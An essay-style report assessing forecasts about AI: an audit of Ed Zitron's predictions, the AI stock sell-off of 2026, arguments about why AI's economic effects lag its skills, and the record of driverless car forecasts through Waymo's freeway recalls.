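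Luu excluded one forecast that the Reddit post had counted as false. The post described it as a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu concedes that events did not falsify this, but excluded it because OpenAI itself expected its costs to exceed its revenue, so any informed person could have said the same with near certainty.

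That is a reasonable choice, since a forecaster could otherwise build a good record from statements nobody doubts, but it means the audit can't give a hit rate for all of Zitron's predictions. ChatGPT's list was not a random sample either, and it was scored by a single reader who plainly found the material exasperating. Luu expects the post to contain errors and has corrected at least one, about which OpenAI model a forecast referred to.

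Luu discloses possible bias. He owns index funds and a few early-stage investments, does not work for an AI company, and once failed a phone interview at one. In 2015 he wrote that people were underestimating AI's ability to take over jobs, which fits his conclusion. In 2022, though, he reviewed well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that their reasoning and results were generally wrong too.

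Luu's most detailed example is a talk from November 2024, in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. On this account, the giants were pushing AI into everything out of desperation. Luu compares it with their accounts, in billions of dollars for calendar years:

| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Operating profit in 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
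|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 165 | 201 | 83 | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 350 | 403 | 129 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 262 | 305 | 143 | 18% |

All three were growing when Zitron spoke and grew faster afterward. His evidence included a fall in Facebook's monthly users, apparently based on an outside firm's estimates, but Meta's own figures show no lasting decline. Defending his claim by saying that Meta is dying slowly would make "dying" useless as a prediction.

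The skeptics' clearest miss was about Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google was aiming for 500 million users by the end of 2025, a target Zitron called "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini had more than 650 million monthly users in November 2025. Luu gives 750 million for the end of that year, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported 900 million in May 2026. User counts are a soft measure, because Google can put its chatbot in front of people who use its other products. But Zitron had also accused Google of doing that, and one of Luu's correspondents pointed out that a company that forces AI on everyone should easily hit a user target.

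Zitron also said that Cursor, a startup that makes an AI code editor, was dying, and dismissed the idea that it could sell for as much as $10 billion. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Luu's note that Cursor sold for $60 billion in 2026. Buyers can overpay during a boom, so the price doesn't prove that Cursor is worth that much, but Zitron's forecast was about the price.

Zitron's forecasts about the technology were wrong in substance as well as in timing. A Hacker News user called simianwords has collected several from 2024, including one that "we're reaching the upper limits about what generative AI can do". Luu traces this to the arguments that developers could not reduce models' hallucinations, or invented facts, much further and that they were running out of text to train on. Luu replies that programmers could already get better code by having a model run its own work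 until the tests passed, and that developers could generate new training material. In January 2026 Zitron was still saying that models were basically the same as a year before.

Zitron also saw signs in 2024 that consumers were losing interest, because ChatGPT visits that January were 11% below their peak. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million in late 2023.

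Zitron's 2024 claim that waiting a year would not truly fix AI video is harder to dismiss. Models became much better at video, and Luu says that AI footage is disrupting the cheaper end of video work. But another forum user replied to simianwords that OpenAI had since withdrawn Sora and that few people wanted AI video for anything except memes and misinformation. Zitron's forecast has some support if "fix" means making AI video profitable.

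Zitron's own posts are consistent with the audit. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron (2025) wrote that in the AI industry "everybody but NVIDIA and consultancies lose money". In *There Is No AI Revolution*, quoted in Birchtree's *Is ChatGPT the next Dropbox or the next iPhone?*, he wrote of the money AI would make, "I do not believe it exists." The first claim was roughly right in 2025 about companies that build models. The second was also a forecast, and sales have contradicted it.

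Luu's harshest criticism is of Zitron's confidence. Zitron said Google's chief executive should have been fired over the company's target, and he compared an OpenAI forecast to a financial crime. Luu reads such language as a probability of at least 99.9999%, which would give any wrong prediction a Brier score of almost 1. Turning insults into probabilities seems unfair, but readers do take Zitron's tone as a sign that he is sure, and it has been a bad guide to whether he is right.

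Zitron has answered this kind of criticism only in general terms. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, says that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he replied that he had learned a lot in those two years. In November 2026, Zitron (2026), in *Bursting Bubbles*, agreed that language models had become a dangerous tool for ordinary cybercriminals, but said this did not disprove his "greater thesis" that people overstate AI's returns and abilities. That thesis is so vague that almost no single wrong prediction could disprove it.

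Heer, a critic of the industry, complains that the press keeps using Zitron as its AI skeptic when more careful skeptics are available. Zitron's record is therefore a poor measure of skeptics in general, for the same reason that Musk's is a poor measure of enthusiasts.

### The bubble forecasts and the 2026 sell-off

Skeptics' financial forecasts are mostly predictions of a bust by a given date, and Zitron has made several. In *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, a March 2024 post, he argued that the industry was near its height, and the summary site Best of AI reports that he gave it three quarters to prove its worth or risk collapse. That September he forecast a "subprime AI crisis" but gave no date for it, in a passage that Gerald Bostock posted to the forum MetaFilter (*The Subprime AI Crisis*, 2024). Zitron argued that AI companies were selling their services far below cost and would eventually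 have to raise prices beyond what even loyal customers could justify.

Asked later when the bubble would pop, Zitron said, "No later than Q2 2026." According to Luu, he added that he no longer thought it very useful to attach dates to his predictions, though he stood by this one.

Marcus has been more cautious, but he has moved his dates too. He predicted that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, and later gave himself partial credit. For 2025 he said, with medium confidence, that the valuations of the major AI companies could well start to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from a little over $150 billion in late 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025.

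Marcus's list for 2026 said that 2025 "will be known as the year of the peak bubble". The share price of Oracle, a software and data center company, had jumped in September 2025 on news of its AI contracts, and Marcus expected people to look back on that month and what followed as the beginning of the end. He added that valuations might rise again before they fell.

Some people who disagree with both men about the technology also expected a crash. *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called a crash "highly likely", though its writers said they hated to agree with Zitron.

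The second quarter of 2026 ended without a burst, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite set a record in October. On November 5 the index lost 5.5% and closed about 12% below that record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters said investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly below its November 5 level.

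Whether this is the crash the skeptics forecast depends on what happens next. A 12% fall is ordinary for a stock market. In the dot-com crash, which Zitron invoked in the title of a January 2026 post, *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble*, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value over two and a half years. On November 20, two weeks after the worst day and almost five months after his deadline, Zitron himself wrote that the bubble "is yet to burst".

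If later observers date the burst to the fall of 2026, his last deadline will have been only about four months too early, which is close to Amodei's error on the share of code that AI writes at Anthropic. The earlier deadline that Best of AI attributes to him, the end of 2024, would still be almost two years too early. Marcus's claim about 2025 would also look weak if judged by share prices, since the market peaked at least nine months after that year ended. He did say that prices might rise first, so the later peak doesn't clearly prove him wrong, but it is unclear what would.

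The skeptics have better evidence on profit. Marcus predicted with high confidence that profits from AI models in 2025 would be "modest or nonexistent", and he was broadly right. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but, according to Fortune, had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. That loss was only about 3% of its $17 billion revenue. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge and is a poor measure of the business.

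The spending commitments are a much larger worry. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, total sales would take thirteen years to reach that sum, even with nothing spent on salaries. If revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter, they would reach it in about two years. But growth was about 144% the quarter before, so the 47% rate can't be relied on. The disagreement over whether the commitments are reckless is almost entirely about how fast revenue will grow.

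Other companies face the same problem on a larger scale. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI, so it isn't directly comparable to Covello's trillion. Still, the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their operations brought in. Their sales and profits were growing quickly, as Luu's figures show, but their spending was too.

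A reader defending Zitron in Tsai's collection plausibly describes how this could go wrong. Programmers are among the heaviest users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and many of them could switch to much cheaper models that anyone can download and run. AI would then be useful and widespread, but the companies that had borrowed to build it might never earn enough to pay for what they ordered.

### "Early, not wrong"

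Defenders of the bubble forecasts often say that Zitron and others are early rather than wrong. Zitron complains that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong", which he treats as a way to avoid the argument. A user replying to simianwords similarly argues that nobody can time a bubble, so Zitron's dates matter less than his analysis.

In a bubble, people buy mainly because they expect others to pay more later, and that expectation can vanish at any time. A careful analyst could therefore know that a price is too high without knowing when it will fall. Rising prices don't prove the analyst wrong, because a bubble has to grow before it can burst.

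But this is a reason to leave out the date, as Covello mostly did. A forecast with a date can miss, and people who acted on it bear the cost of waiting. The Nasdaq closed at about 16,200 on August 5, 2024, at the bottom of that summer's sell-off. In early December 2026, after two months of falling prices, it stood at about 24,200. It would have to fall by another third to return to the level at which many people already thought the AI boom was ending.

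Enthusiasts could use the same excuse. On August 31, 2026, Musk posted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares this post with Musk's missed 2025 date for AI smarter than any human, and fairly objects that Musk had just "quietly push[ed] back the date". Musk's defenders could answer that he was early and that the event is coming, as Zitron's defenders say about the crash, so anyone who accepts the excuse for one man has to accept it for the other.

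Accepting it from neither man is more consistent. Both missed their dates, and neither event has happened since. Amodei's forecast about code has done better, because Anthropic came close to his figure within months of the deadline. Zitron's predicted bust made no comparable progress until very recently, and share prices rose for most of the time after his first warnings.

The excuse of being "just early" doesn't work for forecasts about the technology. A friend of Luu's was struck by how many people called Zitron "just early" under stories about his claim that models had stopped improving. A market crash in 2027 might show that he was right to warn about prices, but the models of 2026 would still be stronger than those of 2024.

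### A crash is not the same as a failed technology

Much of the dispute comes from treating "the bubble will burst" and "AI doesn't work" as one forecast. Zitron often argues for them together, so his readers may expect a fall in share prices to prove both. But the dot-com crash wiped out many internet companies, and internet use kept growing every year.

Luu argues that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless and no better models ever appeared, the existing ones would still have large effects. The failure of particular companies would mostly alter who gets rich. Luu is right about existing models but does not address how much future ones depend on investors. Training and running a leading model takes enormous computing power, which developers are paying for partly with borrowed money and new shares. A severe crash would probably slow progress for some years, and forecasts of a technical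 slowdown could then come true for a financial reason the forecasters did not give.

A crash would also test Zitron's more modest current claim. In the Vanity Fair interview, which Heer quotes, he said that without the "insane financialization" language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. Anthropic alone earned more than half of that in a single quarter, so the estimate looks far too low. But some of AI companies' revenue comes from startups spending investors' cash, and it could disappear in a crash. Anthropic's latest published quarter ended on September 30, before most of the sell-off, so its results can't show whether customers have begun to cut back.

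## The case that each camp errs about different things

People who hold a third view think the direction of a forecasting error depends more on the subject than on the forecaster's camp. In their view, enthusiasts name dates that are too early for machines in the physical world, for regulated work such as medicine, and for changes to the whole economy, while skeptics expect too little from software that improves quickly and sells online. The enthusiasts' worst misses so far concern humanoid robots and AI smarter than any human. Skeptics most underestimated how many people would use chatbots and coding tools, and how much they would pay.

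The best-known short version of this case comes from Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who questioned Amodei about lines of code. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines (forecasts that AGI will arrive soon) had expected, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Patel belongs to neither camp, since he expected AI able to automate 95% of office jobs within a decade or two but thought the models of 2025 fell far short of that.

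### From a skill to an economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor have given the fullest account of why a model's usefulness lags behind its skills. When a model gains a skill, such as writing a working program, standard tests detect it quickly, and enthusiasts forecast such gains fairly well. In an AI Digest survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecast came within a percentage point of the actual score on one set of very hard mathematics problems. But a high score is weak evidence that a model can do the job the test resembles. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the exam mostly rewards recalling the law, which language models do well. Preparing a legal filing takes judgment, and there is no single correct answer to check it against.

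A company then has to turn the skill into a product that works nearly every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For one of their twelve measures, they ran an agent several times on the same task and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. The overall reliability score also includes how well agents cope with changed conditions and how well they judge their own chances of success. Across 15 models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

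How long an AI system takes to improve depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours of games against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let engineers collect data on harder roads, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last.

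Laboratory tests can also hide mistakes. Epic, which makes medical records software, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from its treatment.

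Even a reliable product changes little until firms reorganize around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is electricity, which barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI may be at the beginning of that process. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck 2026), executives said that businesses were spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their workers but that most had not worked out what to do next. That is only an impression, but it fits Chen and Stratton's measurements at software firms, where human reviewers became the bottleneck.

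Some obstacles lie outside any single firm. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. The usual objection is that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but they think people give up too easily on removing it. They ask whether regulators could change the process and what prevents companies from doing more testing in computer simulations. If reforms like these succeeded, medicine would speed up for reasons unrelated to better models.

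### Which products skip a step

Chatbots skip more of the steps that slow adoption than other AI products do. A developer can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, users can ignore bad answers, and no employer has to reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion", because having access to a tool is different from using it well. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The guide also plays down ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months, noting that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. OpenAI's later user counts show that the slowdown did not last.

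Coding tools skip much of the reliability step because a programmer can run the code, see whether it passes its tests, and go back to the earlier version if it doesn't. Patel exempted coding when he said that AI was not yet providing much value. Kapoor and colleagues similarly see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. But companies still have to reorganize, so programmers can adopt coding tools long before their companies produce much more software.

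Driverless taxis have the opposite problem. Passengers can hail them like any other taxi without changing their work habits, but making the cars reliable enough is extremely expensive. This is why Waymo needed many years to get from demonstrations to a paid service.

Medical diagnosis requires both steps, but other medical work is easier. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, partly to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

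The dividing line is therefore how much harm an error can do, which only partly matches the line between software and machines. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said that AI research tools were more useful than agents that shop on the web. Both are software, but a research tool writes a report, while a shopping agent spends the user's money. This would explain why OpenAI's 2025 promise of agents that book hotel rooms went worse than its coding products.

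### What the view predicts

The two camps would miss in opposite directions if they misjudged the delay between a skill's arrival and its wide use. Suppose a skill arrives in year s, making it reliable takes r years, and reorganizing work takes w years. Wide use or a visible economic effect then arrives in year s + r + w. An enthusiast who dates the skill correctly but ignores both delays will be r + w years too early. A skeptic who assumes that every technology needs L years to spread will be L − (r + w) years too late.

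Suppose L is 20 years, Brooks's rough minimum for software to scale up. If the two later steps take two years, the enthusiast's forecast is two years too early and the skeptic's is 18 years too late. If they take 18 years, the enthusiast's forecast is 18 years too early and the skeptic's is two years too late. Either result is possible even if both people know the same amount about AI.

| Product or effect | Making it reliable | Reorganizing work | Predicted delay after the skill appears |
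|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Cheap, because users judge the answers | Hardly needed | Very short |
| Coding tools | Cheap, because tests catch many errors | Needed, especially in code review | Short for use, longer for output |
| Driverless taxis | Very costly | Hardly needed | Long |
| General-purpose robots | Very costly | Needed in many workplaces | Long |
| Medical diagnosis and new drugs | Very costly, with trials and regulators | Needed | Long |
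| National output | Varies by product | Needed across most industries | Longest |

The prediction of small early effects on output also rests on simple arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% per assisted hour. Use has grown a great deal since, but even a large gain per assisted hour has a small effect on national output until AI assists a large share of all work hours.

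The algebra can't explain one kind of error. Neither r nor w can be negative, so an enthusiast who correctly predicts when AI will gain the skill can never be too pessimistic. Yet the short-timeline forecasters in the AI Digest's survey predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies reached, which Epoch AI suggests as a possible counterpoint to Patel's remark. One likely reason is that customers pay for products before they are reliable. A coding tool that makes many errors can still sell well, because a programmer may save hours even after correcting them.

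### Is the obstacle in the model or in the firm?

Patel and the two Princeton computer scientists agree about the pattern but disagree about its cause. Patel calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities. He borrows the writer Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants join an economy right away, without decades of adjustment. An AI with human abilities should be even easier to hire, since it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes.

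Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel's point is that a human employee doesn't need separate training for each small task in each laboratory. His own experience also led him toward this view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), he reported spending more than 100 hours trying to build tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated the models five out of ten.

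Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if models keep improving rapidly. They were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, brought them new supporters, because their argument never depended on progress stalling. They also reject the label of skeptic, which fits them only on timing, and they expect jobs to change more than most economists do.

The immigrant argument works best for office jobs. Employers already have contracts, managers and liability rules for human workers, and foreign doctors usually have to requalify before they can treat patients. Patel's explanation fits the 2025 models well, but better models are unlikely to remove the need for drug trials.

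The two explanations predict much the same record up to 2026 but different ones afterward. If a model could learn a job the way a new employee does, Patel would expect it to spread through offices very quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect the spread to take decades. Cotra, an AI forecaster, leans toward Patel's side, arguing that models mainly lack the ability to notice their own mistakes and to learn from a few examples. If they gained both abilities, they might become reliable without years of data collection. Narayanan thought this unlikely but possible.

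Kokotajlo's group predicts in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make the supposed barriers irrelevant. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the group wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor in late 2025, the two sides still disagreed about whether the next decade would bring radical transformation or gradual growth. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. The pattern of each camp erring about different things could therefore fit every forecast made so far and fail in the 2030s.

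### What would count against it

The best evidence for this view would come from one person forecasting both the technology and its social effects, because that holds the forecaster's temperament constant. Kokotajlo did this in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, its predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction. Narayanan and Kapoor have an obvious interest in that verdict, but they report that Kokotajlo conceded the point in a podcast.

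Strong evidence against the view would be an enthusiast's software forecast that proved wrong by many years, even though errors did little harm and the product required little reorganization. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code comes closest. If the whole industry reaches that share in 2027, his forecast will have been up to about two years early, a short delay compared with those for self-driving cars. If the share stays near half for the rest of the decade, the view's account of coding will be hard to defend.

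An explanation this flexible is also hard to disprove. Someone could excuse any late software product by saying that its errors were serious after all, and any early machine by saying that it skipped a step. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the core of their thesis "a very weak claim". The explanation's supporters need to classify each product before they know the result.

In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan named some tests in advance. He would count it against his view if developers taught an AI a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a laboratory. He also said that a general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be a "big shift", because so many barriers would have fallen at once. In measurements he and Rabanser published in February 2026, reliability had barely improved. But that conclusion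 rests on only two benchmarks, and people with less stake in the answer should repeat the measurements.

The view would be weaker if a physical machine arrived years before skeptics thought possible. If the expensive home robot that Brooks did not expect before 2030 went on sale in 2027, a skeptic would have been seriously wrong in the area where skeptics are supposed to be strongest. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, so they offer an earlier test.

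## Driverless cars: what counts as having arrived

Driverless cars are the longest-running commercial test of the two camps, because executives and skeptics both published dates for them before 2020 and most of those dates have passed. If each camp errs about different things, enthusiasts should have been far too early about cars, which are heavy and can kill people, and skeptics should have been about right. The record mostly fits that expectation, except for one of Brooks's forecasts. How to grade that forecast depends on whether a car counts as driverless when a person in an office can tell it what to do.

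### What the companies promised

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, told a TED conference that his eldest son was 11 and could get a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. This was more a goal than a forecast, but he chose the deadline himself. The same year, according to the Los Angeles Times, Musk predicted that the first fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021.

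Car and ride-hailing companies followed with their own predictions. In August 2016, Ford said it would have a high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals operating in a ride service in 2021. A month later, Lyft president John Zimmer wrote in an essay that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. He also predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

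General Motors (GM), which had bought the startup Cruise, told investors in November 2017 that it planned to launch a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. In late 2018, GM announced 14,000 layoffs and moved resources to electric and self-driving vehicles, according to Sightline (2018), a Seattle research group. A few days later, GM's president stepped down to run Cruise.

In April 2019, Musk said that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020, charging much less than Uber or Lyft (quoted in Brooks, 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*).

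| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, March 2015 | His son will not need a driver's license | About September 2019 | Most people still need one in 2026 | At least 7 years too early |
| Musk, 2015 | First fully autonomous Tesla | End of 2018 | Staff still rode in or followed Tesla's taxis in July 2026 | At least 7½ years too early |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless car in a ride service | End of 2021 | Never launched | Almost 5 years and counting |
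| Zimmer, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars | September 2021 | A small minority in 2026 | More than 5 years too early |
| GM, November 2017 | Driverless taxi service in big cities | End of 2019 | Cruise sold rides in one big city from June 2022 | 2½ years too early |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | None at the deadline | Almost 6 years and counting |

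These forecasters were typical. In early 2017 Brooks copied a list of industry predictions from a website that tracked them, and he has checked it every year since. By January 2026, eighteen of the twenty predictions on his latest version had come due, and he judged that none had come true. He defines self-driving strictly, but few of the predictions would count as true under a looser definition. For example, Audi was predicted to have a fully autonomous car by 2017, and Jaguar and Land Rover by 2024, but none of them sells one.

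Some companies withdrew their predicted dates. The chairman of Mercedes maker Daimler said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, but in 2019 his successor announced a "reality check". Musk kept setting new dates. In July 2020 he predicted cars that could drive themselves anywhere that year, and in December he moved full autonomy to 2021. When he promised unsupervised driving in Texas and California for 2025, Brooks (2025) counted it as the eleventh year in a row that Musk had predicted the same milestone for the following year.

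### What Brooks forecast

In his original post of January 1, 2018, Brooks forecast the arrival of driverless taxis in stages. He expected the first service, in one major American city, no earlier than 2022, with marked stops like those for buses and with limits on weather and time of day. Similar services would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025 and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. A service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere in its area, as Uber does, would come no earlier than 2032.

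Recent versions of the list give 2021 for the first step, but the scorecards of January 2020 and January 2021 gave 2022. The date changed in Brooks (2022), *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, where he also graded the forecast as correct. Brooks says he has never changed the text of that column, so this looks like a copying error. An earlier date is easier to get right, but the grade is the same for both dates because no major city had such a service when 2022 began.

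Brooks gave two main reasons for his dates. The first was that a demonstration is little help in predicting when people will adopt a technology. In the thirty years since the 1987 freeway drive near Munich, engineers had mostly improved the driving and had given little attention to how a car would pick up passengers or deal with police officers.

The second reason was that he expected cities to change around the cars. Cities would set aside special lanes, zones without human drivers and fixed pick-up points, all of which take a long time to negotiate. He thought most people were wrong to imagine driverless cars replacing ordinary ones.

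### From Chandler to San Francisco

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In 2019 it began carrying some passengers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the front seats. Brooks noted in his 2020 scorecard that the first riders were a few hundred people who had already used the service with a safety driver, and that the cars did not run in the rain. The blog MishTalk, quoting TechCrunch, reported that the driverless rides were free and covered only parts of Chandler and two neighboring cities.

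In October 2020 Waymo opened its Chandler service to the public. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, did not count it as driverless because staff still monitored the cars remotely, and Waymo would not say whether each person watched more than one car. He had also pointed out that Chandler was only the 84th-largest city in the country. That objection is fair, since he had forecast a service in a major city.

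Cruise came closest to the first step of Brooks's ladder. In June 2022 it began selling driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco, two and a half years after GM's deadline and in the first year that Brooks had considered possible.

Cruise lasted less than a year and a half after that. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to get off the road. California regulators suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped all its driverless operations. In December 2024 GM closed the service, after nearly ten years and $10 billion.

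Skeptics read too much into Cruise's failure. In January 2024 Brooks wrote that the prospects for robotaxis "took a beating" in 2023 and that no self-driving cars were in service. Five months later Waymo opened its San Francisco service to the public, and the company gave 4 million rides that year. Forecasts made at this low point were too pessimistic, as were those made when technology shares fell in the summer of 2024.

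Waymo added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, on the schedule it had promised. Riders in both cities book through Uber's app. By his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks expected Waymo to keep such promises, and he thought it had a good chance of adding another five cities that year.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about 30 cars. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each one and had to move to the driver's seat in some situations. By October, Tesla had reported at least seven accidents. That month Musk said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but in November he said it would double, to about 60. Tesla did not start its service in any of the six other cities he had named for 2025.

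In December 2025 Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside, but paying customers still rode with a monitor. By July 2026 some of the monitors had moved to a second car. Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi had a person either in it or following in a chase car. A chase car takes the employee out of the passenger's sight but raises costs, because it needs an extra vehicle and driver. On that evidence, Tesla had not yet offered the service that Musk first forecast for 2018.

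Tesla's defenders in an online discussion of Brooks's scorecard thought he dismissed the company too easily. They argued that it owns its factories and can build cars far more cheaply than Waymo can. This could matter a great deal for who wins the market later, but it doesn't make any of Musk's predicted dates more accurate.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. At the start of 2026 it gave free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied in advance. It later enlarged its San Francisco area, but in July Brooks still described the service as not really open to the public. Zoox shows that a second company can build a working driverless car. In the stages described earlier, it falls somewhere between a demonstration and a service that strangers can buy.

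### Waymo at the end of 2026

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo gave 4 million rides in 2024, or about 77,000 a week, so the weekly number has slightly more than doubled each year. The fleet has grown at a similar rate, from roughly 1,800 cars in August 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026.

Fortune also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo chose the comparison, which affects the result, but the difference is so large that it would probably survive a less favorable one. The evidence on deaths is much thinner. The US has about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison.

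In January 2025 Brooks wrote that real data did not support the claim that self-driving cars are safer. He grouped Waymo with Cruise and Tesla, and noted that the whole industry had driven only about 70 million miles, less than 1% of what Americans drive in a day. Waymo alone has since driven almost four times as far as the industry had then, and its safety record is the best reason to think he was wrong on this point.

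Freeways have gone much worse. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after a series of incidents. In June it recalled its cars. Several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. A recall of this kind usually means a software change, without the cars going back to a factory. The freeway rides resumed, and there were more incidents. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic.

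Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Within days it issued two more recalls of its entire fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall still had no fix at the end of November.

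Fortune noted that Waymo said nobody had been hurt, and its city service continued. The trouble with hand signals still matters for the forecasts because Brooks had listed dealing with police officers and temporary signs in 2017 among the problems that driving demonstrations ignored. Nine years later, after driving far more miles, Waymo had not solved either problem.

### The dispute over remote assistance

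When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can send images to a worker, who replies with an instruction but doesn't steer or brake. Brooks gives the example of telling a car to ignore a dark traffic light because the power is out. Separate customer agents talk to passengers, and gig workers using an app called Honk earn around $20 for tasks like shutting a door that a passenger has left open.

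Brooks argues that this is a different product from the one companies promised. In 2017 a self-driving car meant one that could go where its passenger asked without further human input. Most people had in mind what engineers call level 4, in which the car does all the driving in a limited area or limited conditions and never needs a human to take over. Level 5 removes those limits. Brooks says Waymo looks like level 4 from the outside, "but it is somewhat less than that in reality".

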